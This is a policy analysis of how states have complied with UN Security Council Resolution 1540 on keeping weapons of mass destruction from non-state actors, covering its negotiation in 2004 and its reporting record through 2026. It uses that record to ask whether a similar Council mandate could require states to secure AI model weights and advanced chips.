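# The compliance record of UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and what it predicts for a universal duty to secure AI

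## What Resolution 1540 requires and how it might be copied for AI

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted on 28 April 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, meaning anyone who acts without the lawful authority of a government, such as terrorist groups and smuggling networks. The 1540 Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, monitors how states implement the resolution, and a small Group of Experts works under its direction. The Council first set up the Committee for two years. Its mandate now runs until 30 November 2032, according to the Committee's website.

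The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 deal mainly with what states do to one another. Only the chemical treaty requires in any detail that its parties pass criminal laws that apply to private persons. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, Ahlström's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists the events that made this gap look dangerous: the Aum Shinrikyo sect's nerve gas attacks in Tokyo in 1995, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the discovery in 2003 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been running a private supply network for nuclear technology.

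Some people who work on AI policy want governments to also keep terrorists from getting the contents of the most capable AI models and the advanced chips that train and run them. One way to do this would be an "AI security mandate", a second resolution modeled on 1540 that would oblige every state to secure both. The record of 1540 is useful evidence of whether such a mandate would work, and judging that record requires knowing what 1540 demands.

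### Why the decision binds states that signed nothing

A state normally takes on an international duty by joining a treaty, and a state that stays out owes nothing under it. Security Council decisions bind every UN member because, in Article 25 of the UN Charter, members "agree to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council". A state gives this consent when it joins the UN, and the consent covers later decisions.

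The Security Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Article 39 lets it determine that something threatens the peace, and Article 41 lets it respond with measures short of armed force. The preamble of 1540 opens with such a determination, which describes the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as "a threat to international peace and security". An AI security mandate would need a similar finding about models or chips. Under Article 103, Charter duties prevail over conflicting duties under other agreements. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

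Nine governments can, in principle, make law for all the others, and many of the others disliked this in 2004. Some lawyers also hold that the Council may not legislate against a danger in the abstract, as 1540 does, because until 2001 it had used Chapter VII mostly against a particular threat in a particular place. Ahlström answers that this limit comes from the Council's past habits and has no basis in the wording of Article 39. Others object that general legislation is not a "measure" under Article 41, and he replies that the article only gives examples. A further objection concerns armaments. The Charter gives the Council only an advisory role on them, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state is bound only by the limits it has itself accepted. Ahlström does not fully answer this objection, though 1540 regulates what private actors may acquire and leaves the size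 of national arsenals alone. He concludes cautiously that nothing in the Charter puts the resolution plainly beyond the Council's powers.

He adds that the main indicator of whether states accept such a resolution is how far they carry it out. The compliance record is therefore evidence of whether governments accept the Council as a lawmaker, as well as a measure of results.

### The duties, paragraph by paragraph

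The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* has twelve numbered operative paragraphs (OPs), and the first three contain its main obligations.

OP1 concerns a government's own conduct. States must not give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport, transfer or use the weapons or their means of delivery. Ahlström reads the phrase as covering money, goods and know-how as well as the weapons.

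OP2 concerns everyone under the government's jurisdiction. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors the same activities, along with attempts, complicity, assistance and financing. In most countries this requires parliament to act, and some delegations protested that the obligation would be in place before their legislatures had debated it. The definition of a non-state actor does not depend on motive, so it covers profit-seeking smugglers as well as terrorists.

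OP3 is by far the most demanding paragraph. States must set up domestic controls over the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials", which the resolution defines as materials, equipment and technology that could serve such weapons and that appear in relevant treaties, multilateral arrangements or national control lists. The paragraph has four parts:

- Under OP3(a) a state must account for these items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. In other words it must know what exists on its territory and where.
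- OP3(b) requires physical protection.
- OP3(c) requires border controls and police work against illicit trafficking and brokering.
- OP3(d) requires controls on export, transit, trans-shipment and re-export, on the financing and transport that go with them, and on end users, with criminal or civil penalties for violations.

Ahlström says this list could seem totally unrealistic to many developing countries. He also notes that the definition of related materials does not specify which treaties, arrangements or national lists count. Borrowing from existing lists did save the Council from drawing up its own, since export-control groups had been writing them for years.

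OP4 creates the Committee and calls on each state to submit a first report within six months on the steps it has taken or intends to take, so a government could respond in good faith by reporting only plans. OP7 recognises that some states lack the necessary laws, experience or money, and invites those "in a position to do so" to offer help in response to specific requests. No state has to offer help, and the resolution sets aside no fund for it.

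### What the Council "decides" and what it "calls upon" states to do

In a Chapter VII resolution, the verb determines whether a clause is binding. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, while clauses in which it "calls upon", "invites" or "recognizes" are recommendations.

| Paragraph | Verb | Whom it concerns | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OP1 | decides | all states | no support to non-state actors |
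| OP2 | decides | all states | laws that prohibit, and their enforcement |
| OP3 | decides | all states | accounting, protection, border and export controls |
| OP4 | decides; calls upon | the Committee; all states | a Committee for two years; a first report in six months |
| OP5 | decides | interpreters of the resolution | no conflict with the three weapons treaties |
| OP6 | recognizes; calls upon | all states | national control lists |
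| OP7 | recognizes; invites | states able to help | offers of assistance |
| OP8–10 | calls upon | all states | treaties, dialogue, joint action on trafficking |
| OP11 | expresses its intention | the Council | monitoring, and further decisions if required |
| OP12 | decides | the Council | the matter stays on its agenda |

Even careful readers can mistake which parts of Resolution 1540 bind states. Only operative paragraphs 1 to 3 place duties on governments. Ahlström counts five paragraphs in which the Council decides that states shall act, but paragraphs 4 and 5 set up a committee and fix a rule of interpretation. A 2004 briefing paper from Chatham House, the London institute, also counted three major obligations. The resolution obliges states to legislate and only requests a first report. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by a disarmament group that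 follows the UN closely, reverses this, saying that the resolution "calls upon" states to legislate and that they are "obliged" to report.

Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for states that fail to comply. Operative paragraph 11 leaves open "further decisions which may be required", and Article 41 of the UN Charter would allow the Council to impose economic penalties. When many states had still sent no report after two years, the Council adopted Resolution 1673, which urged them to do so "without delay". Ahlström noted that the binding decisions in Resolution 1673 required more work from the 1540 Committee, while the states that had not reported were only urged again to do so.

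### Three things "compliance" can mean

A claim that most states comply with Resolution 1540 could mean that they have reported to the 1540 Committee, that they have the laws OP2 and OP3 require, or that their customs officers, inspectors and prosecutors apply those laws in practice.

Reporting, legislating and enforcing do not always go together. Ahlström's review of the Committee's April 2006 report found governments that cited their existing export-control law as fulfilment of OP2. The Committee did not accept this, because licensing exports does not make it a crime to acquire a weapon. Those states had reported but had not yet passed the laws OP2 requires. Others had legislated but offered little sign of enforcement. 69 states said they licensed sensitive exports and imports, but few of them mentioned penalties or enforcement. In theory, a small state could also have decent laws under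 the chemical weapons treaty without ever having reported to the Committee.

The record is hard to judge because the Council required laws and enforcement but only requested reports, which are the easiest to count. To judge laws, the Committee uses a matrix, a table for each state that records the measures in place. To judge enforcement, it would have to look inside countries, but the Stimson Center notes that the Group of Experts has no agreed mandate even to approach a government unprompted. The resolution also gives no criteria for "appropriate" or "effective", so in Ahlström's view each state in essence decides for itself whether its laws are good enough. The Stimson Center, however, credits the exchange of model laws and working practices with producing some shared understanding of the two words.

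### Weights, compute, and the case for guarding them

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists largely of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Training may be very expensive, but the result is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Compute is the processing power used to train and run a model, and in practice it comes from specialised chips in large data centres.

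*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for keeping both out of dangerous hands. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared. They fear that capable models could help terrorists engineer a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, and they want states to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium.

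Hendrycks and colleagues give two reasons for controlling chips. The first is that compute largely determines capability, and they cite analyses that put the correlation between the compute behind a model and its benchmark scores above 95 per cent. The second is that chips, unlike algorithms or data, are physical objects from a supply chain that a few companies control, so officials can count them. Under their proposal, sellers would need a licence naming the recipient, owners would notify the authorities of every resale, and inspectors would check that declared chips were still where they should be. Firmware could let a chip verify its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to show which country it was in. They don't claim this would stop all smuggling.

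With weights the worry is irreversibility. A thief can strip out a model's safeguards and retrain it for harmful work, and once weights are public, no one can recall them. The authors set their sights lower than one might expect. Keeping a superpower's spies out would take years and drive away foreign researchers on whom American companies rely, so they ask for security good enough to defeat well-funded terrorists and insiders who would leak a model out of conviction. They regard open publication of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction as possibly a far greater threat than theft by a rival power, and they propose an international ban on releasing models with the skill of an expert virologist. (They also use "AI security" for a separate set of measures, the safeguards inside a model that make it refuse dangerous requests. An AI security mandate in the sense used above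 leaves those aside.)

Their choice of precedents is a little odd. They write that the NPT united powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands, but that treaty dealt with the spread of weapons among states, and the Council adopted 1540 largely because the treaty did not address terrorists. The resolution fits their purpose better, though not completely. By "rogue actors" they mean both terrorist groups and small pariah states, and OP1 and OP2 would not apply to a government acting through its own agencies, because it is not a non-state actor. OP3, whose controls aim at proliferation in general, would at least oblige that government's neighbours and suppliers to watch what they sold.

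### Who has proposed a 1540 for AI

So far, hardly anyone has proposed copying Resolution 1540 for AI. Most designs for binding international rules on AI start from treaties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, each with its inspection agency, as the strongest precedents. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement whose members would track their most advanced chips and restrict other states' access to them. That scheme relies on the restrictions to pressure states to join. A Security Council order would bind every state without needing signatures, but with no states outside it, it would lose this inducement.

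The closest proposal to a 1540 for AI seems to be a short paper by Clara Punzi. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, wants the Council to widen the resolution to expressly cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction. The wider resolution would still be about weapons, and would not oblige a state to secure a model because it was capable, or to register a data centre. Punzi argues in part that dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses, appears to fall outside 1540. The resolution's definition of related materials suggests otherwise, because it covers any listed technology that "could be used" to design or produce such weapons. On a literal reading, a state that put a biological design model on its control list because it could be used this way might already have brought it under OP3.

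The Stimson Center's case study suggests that states that have agreed on broad norms for cyberspace could use something like the 1540 matrix to spell out what following those norms involves.

Governments, too, have focused on weapons. The UAE Mission to the UN told the Council that non-state actors might use AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction, and asked governments and technology companies to develop safeguards together. India called the misuse of AI by terrorists "a matter of grave concern" at a Council debate on 24 November 2026 (ETV Bharat, *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). No state is known to have submitted a draft that would oblige all others to secure weights or control chips.

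Twenty-two years of Resolution 1540 show how many governments answer a request from the Council and how long they take, how often parliaments pass the laws it demands, whether poor states get the help they ask for, and how much a handful of experts can manage. An AI security mandate would pass through the same Council and many of the same ministries, so those patterns should carry over to some degree. The record is much less informative about prevention, since nobody knows what terrorists would have acquired without the resolution. 1540 also had a head start from three treaties, two inspection agencies and ready-made control lists. Advanced chips and capable models, however, sit in far fewer places than chemicals and pathogens do, so it is unclear how much a slow and patchy record across 190-odd states predicts about a technology whose security might depend on perhaps a dozen.

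## How the Security Council adopted the duty in 2004, and where it stands on AI

The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 seven months after it was proposed in a presidential speech. The Council first met on AI in July 2023, and more than three years later no government is known to have submitted a comparable draft on AI. Members agreed on more in 2004 than they do about AI now, and the resolution's sponsors also made substantial concessions to get it adopted.

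### The Khan network and the American draft

Ahlström writes that before September 2001, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to private groups was not on the international agenda, even after the nerve gas attacks in Tokyo. Seventeen days after the attacks on the United States, the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which ordered every state to take specific measures against terrorism. Angola's ambassador later called this an unprecedented step because the Council had made law for all UN members.

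Governments disagreed about how close terrorists had come to such weapons. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate on the draft of 1540, the British delegate recalled that Osama bin Laden had called it a duty to obtain nuclear weapons and that his networks had experimented with chemicals and toxins. Singapore's ambassador described a man Thai police had caught in June 2003 trying to sell radioactive caesium. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, thought bin Laden's example also showed how hard such weapons, especially nuclear ones, are to get.

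The A. Q. Khan affair, the other spur to the resolution, only partly fits its focus on non-state actors. RFE/RL reported Pakistan had recently admitted that the father of its nuclear-weapons programme was involved in a network that sold nuclear parts to North Korea and Libya. The sellers were private, but both of these customers were governments. Akram drew on this in the debate, saying that states seeking weapons had often used private actors as their instruments. India's ambassador, Nambiar, said without naming Pakistan that states could not escape accountability by blaming proliferation on private enterprise. According to Ahlström, the affair widened attention from non-state buyers to non-state sellers, which helps explain why the resolution covers smugglers as well as terrorists.

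On 23 September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council for a resolution that would call on all UN members to criminalise the spread of weapons of mass destruction, enact strict export controls and secure sensitive materials inside their borders. The alternative was to amend the existing treaties, but Ahlström thinks this looked unattractive because the negotiations would probably have stalled. Diplomats had recently spent eight years negotiating a protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, without success. Chile's ambassador complained that some states were using the consensus rule to obstruct both that protocol and a ban on producing fissile material for weapons.

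According to Reaching Critical Will, an American draft began circulating among the five permanent members in December 2003, and they debated it for months before showing it to the ten elected members. Akram counted five months of talks among the permanent members, while *U.N. Security Council Unanimously Approves WMD Ban* (2004), a US government account, gives six months for the whole negotiation. Ahlström notes that there is no published drafting record, which lawyers normally consult when a text is ambiguous. The public evidence of what governments wanted therefore comes mostly from the last few weeks.

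The elected members had the text for about four of those weeks. The sponsors revised it three times and met the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, on 6 April. Two days later Brazil circulated an alternative that left out the word "non-proliferation" and referred to denying terrorists access to the weapons. Its ambassador, Sardenberg, said the sponsors were "not really responsive", so he proposed amendments on 20 April. Canada, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland had meanwhile asked for a public debate, and the Council held one on 22 April.

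### The objection that the Council was making law

The Council began that morning with a four-minute meeting to welcome Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Welcomes Libya's Decision to Abandon Weapons of Mass Destruction Programmes* (2004). It then turned to the draft resolution. The fifteen members and 36 other states, more than a quarter of the UN's membership, were listed to speak, and the Council's German president asked each to speak for no more than four minutes.

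The UN's summary, *Concerns over Draft's Implications Balanced by Widespread Agreement with Intent*, has the balance of opinion about right. Cuba, Iran and Syria all said they wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, and the disagreement was over who had the right to order states to do so.

Nambiar told the UN Security Council that India had steered resolutions on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction through the General Assembly, and he accepted that a treaty could take years. But he worried that the Council had begun to legislate for all states and could back its laws with Chapter VII, which might upset its balance with the Assembly, where every state has a vote. "But who will monitor the monitors?" he asked. He also complained that the reporting duties under Resolution 1373 had produced repetitive paperwork without matching results. He said India would not accept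 outside norms on matters for its Parliament to decide, or duties from treaties it had not signed.

Akram went further and questioned whether the Council could require states to legislate at all. He thought it especially unsuited to this subject because the five states with vetoes also had nuclear weapons. He conceded that the threat might be real but argued that it was not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter. He also objected that the draft was aimed at private actors but imposed its duties on states.

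Other non-aligned governments were blunter. Egypt's ambassador told the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004) that the Charter gives the Council no legislative authority. Indonesia said that states can take on legal obligations only voluntarily, Cuba said that they must first sign and ratify a treaty, and Iran said that the Council had no mandate to act as a "global legislature". Malaysia, delivering the movement's joint statement, was milder. It welcomed the draft's purpose, asked for clearer definitions and more time, and preferred to leave out Chapter VII. It did not directly deny the Council's power to legislate.

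The unease also went well beyond the non-aligned states. Switzerland would accept the Council as legislator only in exceptional circumstances, and wanted the measures treated as provisional. Japan supported a resolution but warned the Council to be careful because it was assuming "a lawmaking function". Mexico's ambassador feared the precedent that the draft could set "for the handling of other new issues on the world agenda". He did not name those issues, but the description would cover AI.

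South Africa's Kumalo raised a more practical problem. Materials that could be used in a weapon are also found in hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics, and the draft did not list them, so each country might control different things. He also did not expect export licensing to catch much by itself, because a terrorist group would apply through a front company, which officials could identify only if other governments shared intelligence about it.

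The draft's defenders relied mainly on urgency. The British delegate said that only the Council could act with the necessary speed and authority, and that the measure should not wait on treaty talks of unknown length and outcome. Singapore's ambassador agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said there was no time for one. This was a serious argument, though it would have justified a temporary order better than a permanent one. Several supporters, including New Zealand, described the resolution as a stopgap until states had negotiated something better, but twenty-two years later no treaty has replaced it.

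Other defenders cited precedent. Russia's delegate mentioned Resolution 984 of 1995, on safeguards for states under nuclear attack, but the parallel is weak because that resolution did not tell every government to pass laws. Spain's comparison with Resolution 1373 was closer. France's ambassador, De La Sablière, probably did most to calm the critics by saying that the Council would set the goals while each state chose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures.

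At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), on 28 April, all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1540, but they disagreed about whether the Council was legislating. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that the Council "cannot legislate for the world" and that the sponsors had assured him the text left specific legislation to states. The ambassador of Spain, one of the sponsors, welcomed the consensus because the Council was "legislating for the entire international community". Algeria, which had also doubted the Council's right to legislate, voted in favour on the understanding that this was an exception.

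### What the critics won

Many delegations feared the use of force more than they feared the Council making law. The United States had invaded Iraq the year before over weapons that nobody found, and Chapter VII also allows the Council to authorise military action. Akram objected to a phrase in the draft about combating threats "by all means". Cuba's delegate thought a powerful state might treat the resolution as permission to attack, or to board ships under the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led scheme begun in 2003 to intercept suspect cargo.

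That last suspicion had some basis. Ahlström reports that the United States wanted the Council to authorise the seizure of weapons in transit, since a 2002 incident with the freighter *So San* had shown how little international law lets states do on the high seas. China's ambassador told the open debate that the sponsors had deleted a reference to interdiction at his delegation's request. The final text only calls on states to cooperate against trafficking in ways consistent with international law.

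Brazil and Algeria argued that the resolution did not need to invoke Chapter VII, because Article 25 already made the Council's decisions binding. Failing that, they wanted the Chapter VII reference to cover only the first three paragraphs. The sponsors kept it for the whole resolution, as a political signal and to remove any doubt that the resolution was binding. In return, they repeatedly stated that the resolution authorised no enforcement and that any enforcement would require a new Council decision. The Philippine ambassador said his government took such assurances as "articles of faith".

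| What critics wanted | Who pressed for it | What the sponsors did |
|---|---|---|
| No authority to stop and seize cargo | China | deleted the reference |
| No pressure to join treaties | Pakistan, India | limited treaty clauses to states that are parties |
| No judgement on past conduct | Pakistan | put "henceforth" in the preamble |
| A clear time limit for the Committee | the Philippines, the Non-Aligned Movement | set "no longer than two years" |
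| Disarmament as a matching duty | the Non-Aligned Movement, Germany | mentioned it in the preamble only |
| Chapter VII for three paragraphs only | Brazil, Algeria, Benin | kept it for the whole text |
| A list of controlled items | South Africa, Peru | kept a general definition |
| A call for a treaty on the same subject | Algeria | left it out |

The treaty clauses mattered most to the nuclear states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, had read informal papers suggesting that the Committee might demand to know why a country had not joined. The European Union wanted the resolution to call on all states to promote the treaties, whether or not they were parties, but Pakistan got its way.

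The draft resolution before the open debate gave the Committee a term of six months. Canada, Germany, Chile and the European Union thought that too short, Russia suggested at least a year, and the sponsors settled on two years. Akram, who had called the Committee unnecessary, then listed "no longer than two years" among the changes that let him vote yes. The fixed limit reassured him even though it was longer than the one in the draft. Germany's ambassador, Pleuger, had hoped that after two years the Committee and the resolution would "have fulfilled their task", but the Council has renewed the Committee ever since.

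The word "henceforth" probably mattered more to Pakistan. The resolution applies only to events after its adoption, so nobody could use it to hold Pakistan to account for what Khan's network had already sold. American diplomats did not resist this, and told the open debate that the draft set a standard for future conduct instead of judging the past. Akram also announced that Pakistan would accept no demand for access to its nuclear facilities, "much less inspections", though the resolution contained no such demand.

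Overall, the sponsors kept nearly everything they wanted states to do but gave way on how to compel them. The requirements for laws, accounting for materials and export controls remained. The sponsors dropped the power of interdiction, and a government that ignored the remaining requirements would face no consequence without a further vote. These concessions made a unanimous result much easier to reach, but they also left the Committee to rely on persuasion.

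### Why fifteen governments could agree

The resolution's first advantage was that nobody in the room wanted to defend terrorists' getting nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Even Israel, Syria and Iran, which agree on very little, all told the Council that they opposed it. Members could also remember the attack in Tokyo and the anthrax attacks in the United States, so they had evidence that the danger was real.

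The sponsors could also build on existing treaties and control lists, and say that they were closing a gap in a system most governments accepted. Definitions were still disputed, since Akram refused to be bound by the lists of groups that Pakistan had not joined, but delegations already agreed on the meaning of basic terms such as "nerve agent".

It also helped that the permanent members had little to lose. The resolution restricted other people's access to the weapons and left the permanent members' own arsenals alone. Its duties did bind them like everyone else, as the British ambassador stressed after the vote, but they were the countries most likely to have such controls already. If one of them fell short, it could veto any attempt to enforce the resolution against it. Pakistan also had little to lose, as Akram said it already met most of the requirements.

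Finally, the United States, the Council's most powerful member, had asked for the resolution. The White House called it a high priority in the war on terrorism, and American diplomats spent months negotiating it. In his *Statement on the United Nations Security Council's Resolution* (2004), Bush described the vote as an answer to his call in September 2003.

### AI at the Council since 2023

The Council has discussed AI increasingly often but adopted very little. After the July 2023 meeting, South Korea convened a high-level debate in September 2025. On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. France was the only permanent member to sign. The four countries acknowledged that irresponsible use of AI carries significant risks and undertook to keep its implications for the Council's work under review, but took no position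 on how AI should be governed. Stimson Center analysts, writing shortly afterwards, thought this was deliberate, because UN members are divided over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

Council members come closest to agreeing on a shared threat when they discuss terrorism. The United Nations' *Terrorists' Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026) describes a Council briefing in February 2026. The acting head of the UN's counter-terrorism office said there that extremists increasingly use AI and other technologies to radicalise and recruit people, particularly children and young people. The American delegate called counter-terrorism a prime example of where Council members could come together. Pakistan, again a member, also took part.

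Still, an AI security mandate would address a different danger. A group that writes propaganda with a chatbot can use a commercial product or a model that anyone can download, so guarding weights in a data centre would hardly hinder it. In 2004 the remedy matched the fear better, because governments worried that terrorists would acquire dangerous materials and the resolution told states to secure them. The equivalent fear for AI is that someone will steal a model able to help design a pathogen, and that barely appeared in the UN's account of the February briefing.

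States can use even their shared concern to complain about a rival. At the same meeting, Russia's delegate urged the United States to stop terrorists from acquiring satellite terminals, naming Starlink. A duty to keep advanced technology from terrorists would invite many requests like this one, and most of the companies involved are American.

The Council's most recent effort on terrorism shows how hard it can be to agree on wording. On 11 September 2026, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a reprint of UN News coverage. Such a statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members but lacks the binding force of a Chapter VII decision. The talks were still reportedly tense, over references to specific groups and new language on technology. It is unclear how much of the tension came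 from the technology language, since naming groups has always been contentious. But if members struggle to agree on a non-binding paragraph about technology, they would presumably struggle more with a binding one.

Twelve days later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, briefed the Council in person. The Associated Press (2026) reported that they warned of the risks of the technology their companies build. In 2004 the warnings came from governments, which then had to change their own laws. Executives cannot propose or vote on a resolution, and so far no Council member is known to have turned their warning into a proposal.

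The lack of existing treaties is probably a bigger obstacle. No treaty defines which models a state would have to secure or which chips it would have to track, and no international agency inspects either. The General Assembly has started a different kind of work on AI. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain. In August 2025, as Stimson's analysts note, it set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

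These bodies could help or hinder a Council resolution. The panel might in time give governments an agreed account of which capabilities are dangerous, which would serve part of the purpose that treaties and control lists served for 1540. But Egypt and India argued in 2004 that building on the existing treaties would be better, and a government that disliked an AI resolution could make a similar case for building on the Assembly's new bodies. The sponsors in 2004 could reply that no existing forum was filling the gap fast enough, but that is harder to argue about a dialogue that the Assembly created only last year.

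Developing countries would have a further reason to object. According to Stimson's analysts, many of them said in the September 2025 debate that they feared being left behind. Nambiar similarly complained in 2004 that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries, and China's ambassador insisted on the right of developing states to use science that has both peaceful and military applications. In response, the sponsors of 1540 wrote in the preamble that controls should not hamper peaceful cooperation, though Ahlström points out that they also warned against using peaceful goals as a cover for proliferation. A similar line may not be enough for AI, because nearly all countries want advanced chips for their economies, while few in 2004 wanted nerve agents for that purpose.

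The position of the permanent members has changed the most since 2004. An AI security mandate would apply first to American and Chinese companies, which develop most of the leading models and some of which publish their model weights as a business strategy. The United States and China would be regulating their own industries, a greater burden than any Resolution 1540 placed on them.

The United States is no longer asking for binding rules. In September 2026 President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord (MercoPress, 2026, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*). A government that prefers voluntary commitments from its own companies is unlikely to propose a Chapter VII order for every other country. Given what its delegate said in February,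 it might consider a much narrower text about terrorists, but that is speculation.

The closed talks of 2003 have a partial parallel on AI. On 25 September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular exchange that it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Resolution 1540 also began with a few powerful states talking privately, and the other Council members might find it hard to resist a text on which China and the United States had agreed. But these two have so far only agreed to talk, whereas in 2003 the five permanent members had an American draft in front of them within about three months of Bush's speech. They also use different names for the talks. The Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune (2026) reported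 in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. If the two governments do find common ground, they may also see little reason to bring thirteen other states into it.

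## National reports from 2004 to 2026

After the vote in April 2004, the Council first asked governments for a report, due by 28 October. Reporting was much easier than adopting the laws in OP2 or the controls in OP3, because a foreign ministry could do it without waiting for parliament. Even so, about seven in ten governments missed the deadline. Of the UN's 193 members, 185 have now sent at least one report.

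### The count since 2004

In *Implementing Resolution 1540*, an early study of the reports, Olberg (2006) counted 51 states that reported on time. The 1540 Committee's *Report of the Committee established pursuant to resolution 1540 (2004)* (2006) gives 59. Neither source explains the difference, which may be due to reports that arrived in October and went online later.

| Date | First reports | UN members | Share |
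|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2004 | 59 (Olberg: 51) | 191 | 31% (27%) |
| January 2005 | 86 | 191 | 45% |
| 1 June 2005 | 119 | 191 | 62% |
| 20 April 2006 | 129 | 191 | 68% |
| 1 July 2008 | 155 | 192 | 81% |
| 2016 | 176 | 193 | 91% |
| May 2018 | 181 | 193 | 94% |
| March 2022 | 185 | 193 | 96% |
| March 2026 | 185 | 193 | 96% |

The two figures for 2005 come from Olberg, and those for 2006 and 2008 come from the Committee's reports to the Council. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) reprints the 2008 report in *1540 Committee* (2008). The 2016 figure comes from the Committee's comprehensive review that year. According to the 1540 Committee (2018), its chair wrote in May 2018 to the 12 states that had still not reported, which means 181 had.

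First reports slowed quickly after the deadline. About four arrived each month until April 2006, then about one a month over the following two years. From mid-2008 to 2016 the Committee received two or three a year. The chair of the 1540 Committee told the Council in March 2022 that Mozambique's report had brought the total to 185, and no state has submitted a first report since. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a March briefing by an independent group that follows the Council, still gave 185. UNODA's *1540er* (2026), a newsletter from June, lists contact officials for more than a dozen states but no new first report.

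### How the Committee got governments to write

The Committee was slow to start work. The Council named a chair, Ambassador Mihnea Motoc of Romania, on 9 June 2004, and the Committee issued its guidelines for writing reports on 13 August, eleven weeks before the October deadline. Its first expert started work in February 2005. Some governments that missed the deadline may have been waiting to learn what the Committee wanted.

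Motoc and his successor sent five rounds of letters to the New York missions of states that had not reported, and met diplomats in regional groups. A letter could prompt a report with little in it. Yemen reported two months past the deadline, only after Motoc reminded it, and wrote five lines to say that it possessed no weapons of mass destruction. Motoc also appealed to governments' self-interest, warning the Council in 2005 that traffickers might use the territory of the 67 states that had yet to report, according to UN News' *More than 100 reports due to UN anti-terror panels not yet submitted*.

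The headline's "more than 100" covered reports owed to three bodies. Many of the same states also owed reports to the Council's two counter-terrorism committees, one for Resolution 1373 and one for the sanctions on Al-Qaida and the Taliban. The experts of the three committees discussed a joint approach to these states, and in February 2006 they held a joint meeting in Guyana with the secretariat of the Caribbean Community. This was a sensible way to save effort, since the same staff in a small foreign ministry presumably handled all three requests.

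States also received help with drafting. The United Kingdom wrote its report early and circulated it as a model, and Olberg found that several countries had copied its division into "action taken" and "planned/ongoing action". In the autumn of 2007, the Committee wrote to all 192 UN members and enclosed each state's matrix of measures. The experts had prepared matrices even for states that had never reported, so those governments could correct a draft instead of writing one from scratch. Twenty-six first reports arrived between April 2006 and July 2008, though UNODA's volume does not show how many of them followed this letter.

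By 2018 the Committee was seeking the missing reports state by state. After the chair wrote to the 12 states that had not yet reported, two experts travelled to Mali in October 2018, at its request, to help officials draft a first report. Some months later the UN Security Council heard that 182 states had reported.

It is hard to tell how much any one method contributed, because the Committee used several at once and some governments would have reported anyway. But the effort the Committee made to get each new report rose. In the first months of 2005, it relied mostly on reminders and received 33 reports. In 2018, it was sending two people abroad to obtain a single report.

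### Why the count stopped at 185

In April 2006, 62 states had still not reported, 55 of them in Africa, the Caribbean or the South Pacific. The 1540 Committee attributed the missing reports partly to limited capacity, other priorities and a poor understanding of the resolution. It also acknowledged that a state without sensitive materials might see no need to legislate about them. Such a state would presumably see little need to report either.

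These governments have also faced few consequences for not reporting. Five later resolutions, from 1673 in 2006 to 2663 in 2022, repeated the request for a first report without attaching any penalty. The harshest consequence was probably being named on the Committee's published list of non-reporting states, and a state could get off that list by submitting a five-line report.

By 2008 the Committee also needed the reports less. According to the United Nations' *Progress Has Been Made, but More Needs to Be Done* (2008), it had assembled data on all 192 members from what each state had made available about itself. It therefore had data even on governments that had never submitted a report. This was a reasonable way to monitor states, but it removed one of the reasons for pressing the last few to report.

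The 1540 Committee has continued to ask non-reporting states for their reports. In November 2024 it told the Council that it had approached them that June. In August 2025 its chair reported meetings with several of them during the year, but eight states had still not submitted a report.

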